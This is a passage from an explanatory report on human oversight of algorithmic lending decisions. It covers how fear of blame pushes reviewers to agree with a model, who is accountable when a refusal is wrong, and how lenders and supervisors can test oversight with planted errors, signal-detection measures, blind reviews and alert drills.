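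Prenio and Yong summarised this as a risk for someone who overrules a correct result. Dupont and colleagues describe a wider problem, which makes sense because a reviewer doesn't know beforehand which results are correct, so a penalty for bad overrides will also discourage some good ones. Dupont and colleagues also mention that people feel more responsible when they contradict an algorithm than when they confirm its decision. A reviewer may feel this way even if no court would hold her liable.

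### How blame moves the cut-off

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. One party designs an algorithm that recommends either a safe or a risky action, and a person then chooses between them. Each may have information that the other lacks. Both want to avoid mistakes, but the person faces an extra penalty if she departs from the recommendation and is wrong.

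In lending, refusing is the safe action and approving is the risky one. Let g be the profit the lender gives up by refusing someone who would have repaid, l its loss when a borrower defaults, and b the extra cost to the reviewer if she approves against the recommendation and the borrower defaults. After a recommendation to refuse, she approves only if she thinks the chance of default is no higher than:

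g ÷ (g + l + b)

Suppose Dana's lender earns €300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €4,700 on one that defaults. A reviewer who fears no blame would approve loans with a default risk of up to 300 ÷ 5,000, or 6%, which is the lender's own policy. If she dreads a failed override as much as another €5,000 loss, her limit drops to 3%.

With the phone bill corrected, the reviewer puts Dana's chance of default at 4.5%. On average, the lender would earn €75 from approving such an applicant (0.955 × 300 − 0.045 × 4,700). The reviewer still rejects the application, because her expected cost from blame is €225.

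McLaughlin and Spiess give an institutional and a psychological reason for the extra penalty. Bad outcomes can lead to audits, and an auditor is likely to ask why someone ignored a recommendation. People also tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and they may measure both against what would have happened if they had followed the advice. A reviewer who feels losses twice as strongly as gains would set her limit at about 3.1%, even if her employer never blamed her.

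Overriding a recommendation can burden the reviewer whether or not the applicant repays. Prenio and Yong noted that staff may accept a result to avoid having to justify a different view. If the reviewer dislikes writing the justification as much as losing €100, her limit falls from 6% to 4%, and Dana is refused again. If she dislikes it more than losing €300, she would never approve against the recommendation, even if she knew for certain that the applicant would repay. A lender that requires a page of reasons for each override but only a click for each agreement is therefore discouraging overrides. It could ask for a sentence or two in both cases.

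Refusing someone the model would approve is much less risky for the reviewer. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a manager who turns down a good job applicant may face few repercussions, because nobody sees how that person would have performed. Likewise, nobody sees whether a refused borrower would have repaid. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame may therefore accept the model's refusals and add some of her own, so a lender should expect extra refusals as well as "defensive agreement".

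In this model, a larger extra cost never improves decisions. It can make a recommendation worse than none when the person knows much more than the algorithm but is too afraid of blame to use what she knows. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest recommending the safe action less often, or giving no recommendation in doubtful cases. Dana's lender could, for example, send files in the referral band to reviewers without the word "refuse". Sargeant and colleagues' legal argument for showing every prediction, with a warning flag on the uncertain ones, would count against this.

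These results assume that the reviewer otherwise wants what the lender wants. If she doesn't, pressure to agree may help, as McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge. An underwriter who likes to please car dealers might make better decisions if he faced a penalty for overrides. In the experiments described earlier, people also rejected a lot of correct advice, though few of them had any reason to fear blame. Loan officers at the Chinese lender that Chen and colleagues studied often approved loans against the AI's advice. McLaughlin and Spiess's paper is theoretical and doesn't show how large b is at any real lender.

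### What mock jurors think of people who overrule AI

The closest experiments on blame come from medicine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits. The radiologist being sued had missed something on a scan, which in one case was bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

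| What jurors learned about AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Over 56% |
| It missed the bleed too | 50% |
| It missed the bleed too, and a stated share of its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but jurors judged it most harshly when the AI had been right. Agreeing with a wrong AI offered little protection, since half the jurors still sided with the patient. It offered more when jurors knew the AI made errors. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, says this knowledge also makes people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict AI.

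*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) compared the two bad outcomes in the table about Dana more directly. About 2,000 American adults each read one version of a story in which an AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual one for a cancer patient. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient, so the doctor had either followed wrong advice or overruled right advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

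In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants. They also asked German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on independent experts rather than lay jurors.

| Who judged | Standard advice: accepted | Standard advice: rejected | Unusual advice: accepted | Unusual advice: rejected |
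|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| US public, repeat | 5.5 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| German public | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| German physicians | 6.0 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 |

All four groups thought it less reasonable for a doctor to reject standard advice from the AI than to accept it. A doctor who rejected it went against both the AI and normal practice. But people did not always judge a doctor more harshly for disagreeing with the AI. In the newer samples, accepting and rejecting unusual advice received statistically equivalent ratings, and the German public very slightly favoured the doctor who rejected it.

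A lender's written policy is probably the closest equivalent in lending to standard care. If the policy treats a bill as unpaid until the bureau reports it paid, a reviewer who approves Dana departs from both the policy and the model. If the policy requires reviewers to accept a receipt, approving her is normal practice, and a later default should look less like the reviewer's fault. This is an inference from medicine, but a lender can act on it at little expense.

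The experiments don't show how often or how severely people blame loan reviewers. A refused applicant will usually complain about the lender, and an auditor or manager is more likely than a jury to judge the override. In the medical stories someone always got hurt, so jurors considered doctors who followed wrong advice as well as those who overruled right advice. Lenders seldom discover that a refusal was wrong, so the advantage of agreeing with the model could be greater for a loan reviewer than these ratings suggest, at least when the model recommends a refusal.

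Bernstein's team ran a follow-up experiment with 282 participants, according to the abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors faulted a radiologist who looked at a scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and missed the bleed, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked twice. Both radiologists reached the same wrong conclusion, so the second look reduced the blame without helping the patient. A lender worried about blame could likewise add a second signature to every override and protect its staff without correcting any more errors.

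### Blame without control

The reviewer discussed so far has useful knowledge but also a reason not to use it. A clerk who confirms 300 refusals a day is named on every file, even though she has neither that knowledge nor the time to examine each case.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest person can absorb the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

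One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only the signal sent to the valve. Operators who were misled by the light made the accident worse, and early accounts put much of the blame on them. A reviewer whose screen shows "unpaid bill" when no payment has been reported yet is in a similar position.

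Elish's evidence comes mainly from aviation and nuclear power. In the credit cases in earlier sections, authorities and courts pursued companies: SCHUFA, Earnest, and the firms that Berlin and Hamburg fined. Lending staff seem more likely to take the blame inside the firm, through a poor appraisal or a lost bonus, or in a letter that attributes Dana's refusal to "human error".

Human oversight can also make a bad system look acceptable. Ben Green, who ran the loan experiments with Chen, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies legitimise flawed or controversial tools because agencies and vendors can answer any objection by saying that a human makes the final decision. That answer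 also helps them avoid responsibility for harm the tools cause.

Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency, which would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. His survey covers governments, and a private lender has no comparable democratic process, but its risk committee could refuse to count human review as a safeguard until someone has tested the reviewers.

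His critique implies that a model too unreliable to run alone doesn't become safe just because a clerk approves its decisions. It doesn't imply that lenders should remove reviewers, and Dana did need one.

### The case for naming someone senior

Buckley and colleagues are much more optimistic about personal responsibility, provided that it falls on the right people. They worry about the "black box" defence, in which a firm argues that nobody could have understood or foreseen what its AI did, so arguably only the AI is to blame. They doubt that supervisors can solve this from outside, so they want to use the personal responsibility regimes that already exist in places such as Australia, the EU and the UK. If a named manager must answer for the AI, she can't defend herself by saying it was opaque. She has to find out how it works, limit what it does, or stop using it.

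Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failures of a system they barely control. Holding the manager responsible avoids this problem to the extent that she has real control. Unlike the clerk, she can pay for an audit, renegotiate the vendor's contract or withdraw the model. But if the vendor won't let her inspect the model and her chief executive won't let her drop it, she too will be blamed for failures she had little power to prevent.

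Under the UK's regime, a regulator generally has to show that an executive did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area before it can act against her. Relying on a supplier does not always count as taking reasonable steps. In April 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to oversee a supplier during the bank's move to a new IT system.

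The reasonable-steps test is fair to managers, but it gives them a motive to collect proof of diligence. A review team provides visible proof and costs less than rebuilding a model. Green's objection therefore applies here too, unless the supervisor asks what the team has corrected.

### One wrongful refusal, traced upwards

Imagine that Dana's application goes differently. She tells the reviewer on the phone that she has paid the bill. The reviewer has no rule for disputed bills and four minutes left for the file, so she follows the recommendation and refuses the loan.

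A year earlier, the model's vendor had warned the lender that phone companies often take months to report payments. The model owner filed the warning and did nothing else. The senior manager for lending had set a target of 40 files a day and a bonus that shrinks each time a loan approved by override defaults. The board had approved the arrangement after a presentation that described human review as protection against wrong data.

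| Who | What they could have done | Their best defence | The weak point in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Asked Dana for a receipt | She had no rule, little time and a bonus to lose | She knew that Dana disputed the bill |
| Model owner | Required a check of every disputed bill | The model passed its accuracy tests | He had read the vendor's warning |
| Vendor | Given recent phone bills less weight | It told the lender about the delay | It sold the model for credit decisions without fixing the problem |
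| Senior manager | Changed the target and the bonus | Nobody reported any wrongful refusals to her | She never asked for a check on refusals |
| Board | Asked how many wrong records reviewers had corrected | It relied on what managers said | It approved a safeguard without seeing any results |

Each of the five could have prevented the refusal or made it less likely, so no single one is to blame. This hardly matters to Dana, because she deals with the lender, and supervisors expect the lender to answer for a vendor's model as well as its own. But it matters inside the firm, which will decide what to change based on whom it blames.

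A lender that disciplines the reviewer and changes nothing else addresses the smallest part of the problem. If 400 of its applicants a year have a paid bill that still appears as unpaid, and this reviewer handles 15 of them, better work on her part would protect 15 people. The model owner could have protected all 400 with one rule. The senior manager could have protected those 400 and also people with other kinds of wrong records, because her target and bonus discourage reviewers from investigating any of these errors.

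She still bears some of the blame. She had a fact that nobody above her had, and asking for a receipt would have taken a minute. A reviewer who expects the firm to excuse every careless refusal has less reason to check.

### Does the pressure stop with the manager?

Making the senior manager liable changes the manager's incentives, but the reviewer still has an incentive to agree with the model. How the liability affects the reviewer depends on what the manager fears and what the manager can see.

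Suppose reviewers approve 100 applicants like Dana, whose corrected records give them a 4.5% chance of default. Four or five will probably default, and the lender will still make about €7,500 on the group. A manager who worries about credit losses, and whose reports list only failed loans, will see only four or five failed overrides. If the reviewers had refused all 100, her reports would have shown nothing. She can protect herself by demanding more signatures or by cutting reviewers' bonuses when overrides fail. Either measure shifts her liability to the reviewers, who have the least power to change the system, and the default risk they will accept falls towards 3%.

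Liability for wrongful refusals would push her the other way, but only if somebody checks whether refusals were wrongful. She might then have staff recheck a sample of refused files and reward reviewers for correcting wrong records. But a manager who fears a discrimination case could respond more crudely by setting a quota of approvals, which reviewers would meet by approving people who can't afford the loans.

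The Chinese lender's experience suggests that holding reviewers responsible for results can improve some decisions and worsen others. But the company kept no comparison group under the old rules when it began judging officers explicitly on defaults, so another change at the same time could also explain the results.

A lender can reduce the conflict by judging reviewers on what they knew and did when they made the decision, rather than on how each loan turned out. Dupont and colleagues recommend that firms include rules for human validation in their internal control procedures, partly because the person who validates a result takes on responsibility for it. For example, when an applicant disputes a bill, Dana's lender could require the reviewer to ask for a receipt, correct the record and run the score again.

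Dana would then score 642, and the model would recommend approval. The lender would still log the correction, because the capital rules treat changed inputs as overrides when a lender also uses the model to calculate its capital requirements. But the reviewer would no longer be going against the model's recommendation. If Dana later defaulted, her default would be among those the lender already expects from borrowers with that score.

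## How can a lender or supervisor tell whether oversight works?

A lender can tell its reviewers to ask for a receipt whenever an applicant disputes a bill, but it still has to find out whether they do. The easiest figure to look at is the override rate, the share of cases in which reviewers overrule the model, but on its own it is weak evidence of whether oversight works. Suppose two teams each review 10,000 applications and overrule the model in 100 of them, or 1%.

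| | Team with a good model | Team with a poor model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors before review | 100 | 500 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 80 | 50 |
| Correct results that reviewers reverse | 20 | 50 |
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Errors after review | 40 | 500 |

Reviewers remove most of the good model's errors, but they do not reduce the number of mistakes the lender makes with the poor model.

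In its 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS describes an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether the officers judged independently. A high override rate can also indicate a problem. According to the EDPS's 2026 checklist, a system that often needs human intervention to work properly has a design fault, and nobody should put it into use until the fault is under control.

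A change in the override rate can be more informative than its level. If overrides fall from 4% to 1% in the month when the lender raises its reviewers' daily target, and neither the model nor the applicants have changed, the lender should suspect that the higher target caused the drop.

### Planting errors in the queue

Airport security has a similar problem, because few bags contain a weapon. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray screening at unpredictable intervals and tells the screener at once whether she found them. The EDPS recommends the idea for other kinds of oversight, and its checklist includes regular planted anomalies, with a record of how accurately and quickly people respond. Dana's lender could do this as follows:

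1. Staff copy an old file whose correct answer they know, change the identity, and plant a mistake, such as a paid bill that appears as unpaid.
2. They prepare a similar number of files without a mistake, to see how often reviewers reverse correct results.
3. Both kinds go into the ordinary queue with the model's recommendation. If only a phone call would reveal the mistake, a colleague plays the applicant.
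4. The software records the decision, the time and the documents the reviewer opened, and stops the file before it reaches the payment system or a credit bureau.
5. The reviewer learns soon afterwards whether she was right.

The lender refers 400 applications a day. If it adds eight files with a mistake and eight without each day, it will have 200 of each after 25 working days. Reviewing them will take about 67 hours. If the team catches 80 of the 200 mistakes, its catch rate is 40%, give or take seven percentage points. Each of the nine reviewers will have seen only about 22 mistakes, so the margin for an individual is about 20 points either way, which is too wide for ranking people or setting bonuses.

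Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure, since people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a referral band where a fifth of the model's results are wrong, eight planted errors a day make little difference. But if the model is wrong only 2% of the time, eight planted errors in 400 files double the number reviewers see. That may make reviewers more alert, which benefits applicants for as long as the lender keeps planting errors.

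The lender can also plant pairs of files that are identical except for names suggesting different ethnic groups, and give each file in a pair to a different reviewer. If reviewers ask for a receipt in 70% of the files with one group's names and 50% of those with the other's, the lender has found unequal treatment without holding data on real applicants' ethnicity.

### Hits and false alarms

Reviewers could also reach a catch rate of 40% by overruling the model at random in 40% of cases. Psychologists tell skill from suspicion with signal detection theory, which Langer and colleagues applied to human oversight in 2024. The signal here is a wrong result from the model. A reviewer who overrules it scores a hit, and one who overrules a correct result raises a false alarm. Her sensitivity, written d′, is:

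d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 3% becomes −1.88. A reviewer who overrules right and wrong results at the same rate has a d′ of 0, however many errors she catches.

| Reviewers | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented team from the earlier calculation | 40% | 3% | 1.63 |
| The same team after an instruction to trust the model less | 60% | 8.5% | 1.63 |
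| The same team with quick access to receipts | 60% | 3% | 2.13 |
| Real participants whose AI was right in 75% of trials | 39% | 28% | 0.30 |

The invented team and the real participants catch almost the same share of errors, but the participants are far worse at telling errors from correct results. Instructing the team to trust the model less makes its reviewers more willing to object, but no better at recognizing errors. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, they correct one more error in every 100 applications but also reverse about five more correct results. A lender that tracked only the share of errors caught would wrongly conclude that oversight had improved.

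*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) builds on Langer and colleagues' approach. Overseers look for cues that something is wrong, so a firm should first check whether they can detect those cues. A badly designed screen, too little time, poor training or low motivation can stop them from noticing, and the employer is responsible for fixing most of these problems.

The lender should report d′, which measures how well reviewers distinguish faulty decisions from sound ones, separately for each type of fault, because a single figure for all of them would be misleading. A reviewer can find signs of an outdated phone bill in the file, but nothing in the file shows that a rule has a disparate impact, so even the best reviewer may have a d′ of 0 for that fault.

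### A second reviewer who can't see the score

Planted files contain only the mistakes that someone thought of. To find others, the lender can give real files to a second reviewer who doesn't see the score. The EDPS distinguishes sequential checks, in which one person confirms or challenges another's decision, from parallel checks, in which two people decide without knowing each other's answer. Parallel checks keep an early mistake from influencing both people.

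Suppose reviewers who see the model's score agree with the model on 97% of 300 files, while colleagues who review the same files without the score agree on 84%. The score is evidently influencing the reviewers, but the model may be right in many of the cases where the colleagues disagree with it. Someone has to check the facts of those cases to find out. The colleagues' review alone takes 50 hours.

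An easier method, which the EDPS suggests for work that isn't urgent, is to have each reviewer record a provisional decision before seeing the score. The lender can then count how often reviewers change a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the score, at least where it can establish the right decision.

Whichever method the lender uses, it needs a sample that includes both approvals and refusals. The EDPS gives 10% of logged decisions as an example of a sampling rate. Its 2025 paper recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the model's confidence is low. It also warns that sampling finds harm only after it has happened and doesn't help people whose files aren't sampled.

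### Reasons, minutes and groups

Lenders can find out which overrides to question by linking the reason codes they already record to repayment data. For example, if loans approved with the code "bill paid, receipt seen" default at 4% and those coded "strong applicant" default at 11%, the lender has reason to question overrides coded "strong applicant".

A lender can use time per case to prove that a review was too short to be real, as with the clerk who has 90 seconds and no file, but not to prove that a review was good. In one loan experiment described earlier, participants with a GPT-4 assistant took the longest and were also the least likely to stand by a correct answer. If the lender sets a minimum time, reviewers can leave files open while they do something else. It is probably better to record whether the reviewer opened the payslip.

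Equal override rates can hide unequal treatment of two groups. If the rate is 4% in both, the overrides may all be approvals in group A and all refusals in group B. For each group, the lender should therefore count low-side overrides (approvals below the cut-off) per 100 referred applicants below the cut-off, and high-side overrides (refusals above it) per 100 referred applicants above it.

### Applicants whose repayment nobody sees

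The two directions also differ in what the lender can learn afterwards.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Model would approve | The lender sees whether the borrower repays | High-side override: the lender never finds out |
| Model would refuse | Low-side override: the lender sees whether the borrower repays | The lender never finds out |

After a year or so, the lender can compare the default rate among low-side overrides with the 6% it is willing to accept. The missing-outcome problem rules out this test for high-side overrides, because the refused applicants have no loans to default on. A reviewer who refused everyone would therefore have no defaults on record.

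The most direct remedy is to approve some of these people anyway. Suppose the lender makes loans to 200 applicants chosen at random from the high-side overrides. As before, it earns €300 on a loan that is repaid and loses €4,700 on a default. If the reviewers were right and 20% default, the trial costs €140,000. If they were wrong and only 4% default, the lender makes €20,000. Smaller differences take more loans to detect, and the lender would need about 550 to tell a default rate of 9% from one of 6%.

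Borrowers who default are also left with debts and damaged credit records. The EU's new consumer credit rules require a favourable assessment, so they seem to leave little room for lending to people a reviewer has just judged unlikely to repay.

A lender can avoid such deliberate lending by assigning files to reviewers at random and comparing strict reviewers with lenient ones. Suppose a lenient reviewer approves 500 of 1,000 files, and 25 of those borrowers default. A strict reviewer approves 400 of another 1,000, and 16 default. If the lenient reviewer would approve everyone the strict one would, her 100 extra approvals led to nine extra defaults. At a 9% default rate, the strict reviewer was right to refuse them. But a difference of nine defaults could easily be due to chance, so the lender would have to combine results from many reviewers. It would also learn nothing about applicants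 whom even the lenient reviewer refuses.

Credit bureau records may show whether a refused applicant later repaid a similar loan elsewhere. Checking them costs little where the law permits it, but this leaves out everyone who found no other lender. A different interest rate or loan size can also change who defaults.

Statisticians can also estimate refused applicants' missing outcomes from those of approved applicants with similar scores, a method called reject inference. This works badly for overrides, because a reviewer refuses someone above the cut-off for a reason the score doesn't reflect, such as an employer's closure. Approved applicants with the same score are therefore a poor guide to whether that person would have repaid.

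A lender can find some errors without repayment data. If staff phone 100 refused applicants and find that 12 were refused because of an incorrect record, the lender knows it made 12 mistakes, whether or not those people would have repaid. For a lender worried about cases like Dana's, this is the cheapest check and perhaps the most useful.

### Testing the overseer

An overseer depends on alerts, which can also be hits or false alarms. Suppose Dana's lender tracks 200 measures a day, such as each group's approval rate and the share of applications with no recorded income. If each measure crosses its alert threshold by chance on 1% of days, the overseer gets about 730 false alerts a year. If five real faults a year each trigger one alert, fewer than one alert in 100 is real, and the overseer will learn to ignore alerts.

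The lender could raise an alert only when a measure crosses its threshold two days running. That would leave about seven false alerts a year if the days are independent, but each real fault would affect another day's 2,000 applications before the alert. It makes more sense to vary the rule by the type and size of the change. A sudden jump in missing incomes has few harmless explanations and could justify an immediate pause, whereas the lender should investigate a small change in an approval gap first.

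Alerts can also cover individual decisions. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) presents a monitor that warns a person when an output may be unfair. At the least, the warning prompts her to check whether the output is plausible. With experience, she may begin to predict which cases the system will treat unfairly.

Someone must have the authority to stop the system after an alert, as the EDPS recommends. The lender should name that person and a deputy, and say who is on duty at weekends. It can then run a drill by feeding a fault into a copy of the system without warning the overseer. The results might look like this:

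| Interval | Time taken | Likely reason if it is long |
|---|---|---|
| Fault to alert | 5 hours | The threshold is too loose or the data arrive late |
| Alert to pause | 19 hours | Nobody on duty had authority to stop the system |
| Pause to repair | 2 days | The vendor has no duty to respond quickly |
| Repair to the last applicant put right | 3 weeks | The lender can't tell whom the fault affected |

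In a real incident, about 2,000 people would have applied in the 24 hours before the pause. The lender would have spent most of that time looking for someone to make the decision, so a better statistical test would hardly have helped. The measurement should also include the last interval, because repairing the model does not help people it has already refused.

The lender also needs a fallback for the pause, because its nine reviewers could not handle all 2,000 applications a day. The overseer could hold only the refusals, return to an earlier version of the model, or send reviewers only the applications that the fault affects. A drill should include the fallback, since an earlier model may no longer work with today's data.

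In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) acknowledged that AI agents increasingly act too fast for practical human oversight. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) explains that the SAFR framework therefore uses checkpoints to verify that a proposed action falls within set limits, and to record the action, before the agent carries it out. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* likewise attributes the FSB's advice on oversight to the limits of human review at scale. A lender can test a checkpoint much as it tests a reviewer, for example by having the agent propose a payment above its limit and seeing whether the payment goes through.

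### Why reviewers fail a test

A poor result in these tests doesn't reveal its cause. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions, which the EDPS adapted in its 2025 paper. The tests in the last column are suggestions for a lender.

| Sterz and colleagues | EDPS | A test in lending |
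|---|---|---|
| Causal power: she can make a relevant difference | The system lets her intervene and override | Override a planted refusal and check that the approval letter goes out |
| Epistemic access: she knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | She has the information to evaluate a decision | Plant errors of different types |
| Self-control: she can choose an action and carry it through | She has agency and can override when appropriate | Compare catch rates early and late in a shift |
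| Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk | Her intentions fit the role | Plant errors that harm applicants and errors that harm the lender |

If reviewers catch 70% of the errors that would cost the lender money but only 30% of those that would wrongly deny an applicant a loan, they know how to find errors, and the lender should examine what it rewards them for.

The EDPS gives examples of people who had formal powers but could not or did not use them. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated demands for repayment of welfare benefits. Management set targets that rewarded the number of notices, and many employees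 processed them without proper review.

Sterz and colleagues' "if and only if" claim is close to true by definition. Epistemic access includes knowing that a risk is imminent and what would avert it, and someone who knows this, can act and wants to act will usually succeed. The hard part is finding out whether a given reviewer has that knowledge, which her job description won't show. A lender or supervisor might find out by planting errors in the cases she reviews.

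The consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), equates the legal category of decisions "based solely on automated processing" with decisions that lack meaningful human intervention. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarises the final guidance of July 2025, which applies to all sectors and sets out a four-pillar framework. Assessors must consider all relevant factors, not only those the algorithm uses. The authority's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), mentions loan applications as an example of algorithmic decision-making.

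A reviewer who conscientiously weighs each applicant's letters and receipts might meet the Dutch standard and still miss most errors, while a reviewer who sees only the model's inputs would have trouble meeting it even if she caught many. Sterz and colleagues would judge both by whether they reduce risk. A lender has to meet the legal standard, but it can't use compliance as evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

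### Evidence before launch

Green proposes that government agencies produce evidence that human oversight works before they use an algorithm. A lender could adapt his proposal by comparing decisions on past applications made by the model alone, by reviewers alone, and by reviewers with the model. The risk committee would approve human review as a safeguard only if reviewers with the model made fewer errors than the model alone. Past files don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so the test should also include planted errors that the staff running it know how to correct.

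Sterz and colleagues read the research more hopefully than Green does. They call the overall evidence mixed, but they point to cases in which people found a machine's errors and to progress in understanding what helps them do so. On this view, a team that fails the test may still be able to do the job if it has a better screen or more time.

In one design, the system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system decides, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. This has improved accuracy in some tasks, but it helps less with loan decisions. A set containing both "approve" and "refuse" rules out neither, so the method becomes an ordinary referral band that sends uncertain cases to a person.

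Green's proposal faces two further objections. The first is that a good result before launch can go out of date, because staff in a trial know that someone is watching, and their attention may fade once the model has been right for a year. The EDPS wants organisations to reassess oversight whenever they update the system, which partly answers this. The second is that the proposal requires proof only for the new arrangement. Loan officers who work without a model make errors and can discriminate, and few lenders have had to prove that theirs don't. A fair test would therefore include the lender's existing process.

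Johann Laux, whose 2023 proposal the EDPS describes, starts from the assumption that overseers may be biased, careless or self-interested. He calls his approach "institutionalised distrust". It has six principles, and a lender could apply them roughly as follows:

- Justification: explain in writing why it needs the model and what the model should achieve.
- Periodic mandates: rotate the people who audit it.
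- Collective decisions: have more than one person judge whether oversight works.
- Limited competence: keep each overseer's remit narrow, so that nobody controls the model, its tests and the reports on them.
- Accountability in law: make sure that applicants can challenge the result in court.
- Transparency: publish how oversight works and how it performed in tests.

Laux doesn't claim this would make AI risk-free. The EDPS adds that it may fail if the organisation's norms are biased, since two reviewers who share the same assumption about an applicant will make the same mistake.

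### Keeping people who can still judge a loan

All of this requires staff with time and skill. The EDPS suggests a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and rotation so that people don't act out of habit. It also recommends training with past failures, and in its 2025 paper cites research showing that people who experience a system's failures during training are less prone to automation bias. For Dana's lender, last year's wrong refusals would make better training material than a presentation about how the model works.

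*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an output is right, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. A lender needs both, because an underwriter knows that severance pay can cover the months until a pension begins, and an oversight expert knows how many applications it takes to confirm a gap.

Underwriting skill can fade when a model makes most of the decisions. New staff who see only referred cases never learn what an ordinary file looks like, and after some years the lender may have nobody who can take over when the model stops. The EDPS recommends periodically testing people's decisions without the system. If each of the nine reviewers decided ten files a week without a score, it would take them a combined 15 hours a week. This would give the lender blind second reviews and keep staff in practice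 for taking over from the model.

To oversee the model, directors need to know enough to ask for the right figures. The FSB (2026) meant its June practices to help them, and Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) notes that the FSB "strongly" encouraged boards to consider safeguards. A board that hears "reviewers agree with the model in 99% of cases" shouldn't take this as good news without asking how many planted errors the reviewers caught, how many correct results they reversed, and how long it took to stop the system in the last drill.

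### Where the 70–75% figure comes from

*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), a reader's letter published in The Business Times in November, reported that McKinsey had found that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The letter sensibly argues that a bank should ask what risk a human checkpoint is meant to reduce and whether it does so.

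The figure comes from *Where AI agents pay off*, an article for business leaders by the consultancy McKinsey, and concerns an AI agent that performs a customer-service task in banking, not one that decides on loans. Tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, make up another 20–25%. McKinsey presents these numbers as its experience so far and gives no sample of banks or method of calculation. The numbers also exclude fixed costs, such as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. They are a consultancy's estimates and not a sound basis for a lender's budget.

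Oversight can make up a high share of an agent's variable cost just because tokens are cheap, so a high share doesn't show that oversight is expensive. McKinsey expects experts to review 10–20% of the runs in which an agent signs up new bank customers. If they review 15% at €10 each, oversight costs an average of €1.50 a run. With tokens at €0.50 a run, that is 75% of the variable cost. If the token price halves, the share rises to 86%, although the cost of review stays the same.

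McKinsey advises firms to redesign their work so that fewer cases need review and each review is simpler. That saves money, but a lender that measures only cost per application can't tell whether it has removed useless reviews or useful ones, like the review that caught Dana's phone bill. It should also track the cost per error corrected.

### What supervisors require now

No supervisor discussed so far requires lenders to plant errors, repeat reviews without the score or reach a minimum catch rate. The closest binding duty, under the capital rules, is to track overrides separately.

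| Test or measure | Who asks for it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tracking of overrides and their results | Basel capital rules | Binding on banks that calculate capital with their own models |
| A way for people to stop the system | Qatar Central Bank; EU AI Act | Binding in Qatar; in the EU from December 2027 for credit scoring |
| Analysis of override patterns and checks on overseers | FSB | Voluntary |
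| Error-detection rates, planted errors, reaction times, decisions without the system | EDPS | Self-assessment for EU institutions |
| Minimum catch rate or maximum time to correct a fault | None of them | Not required |

The law firm DLA Piper considers the EDPS's checklist useful to companies because it gives them a concrete way to assess whether oversight can work. The EDPS says the checklist is not a formal compliance tool.

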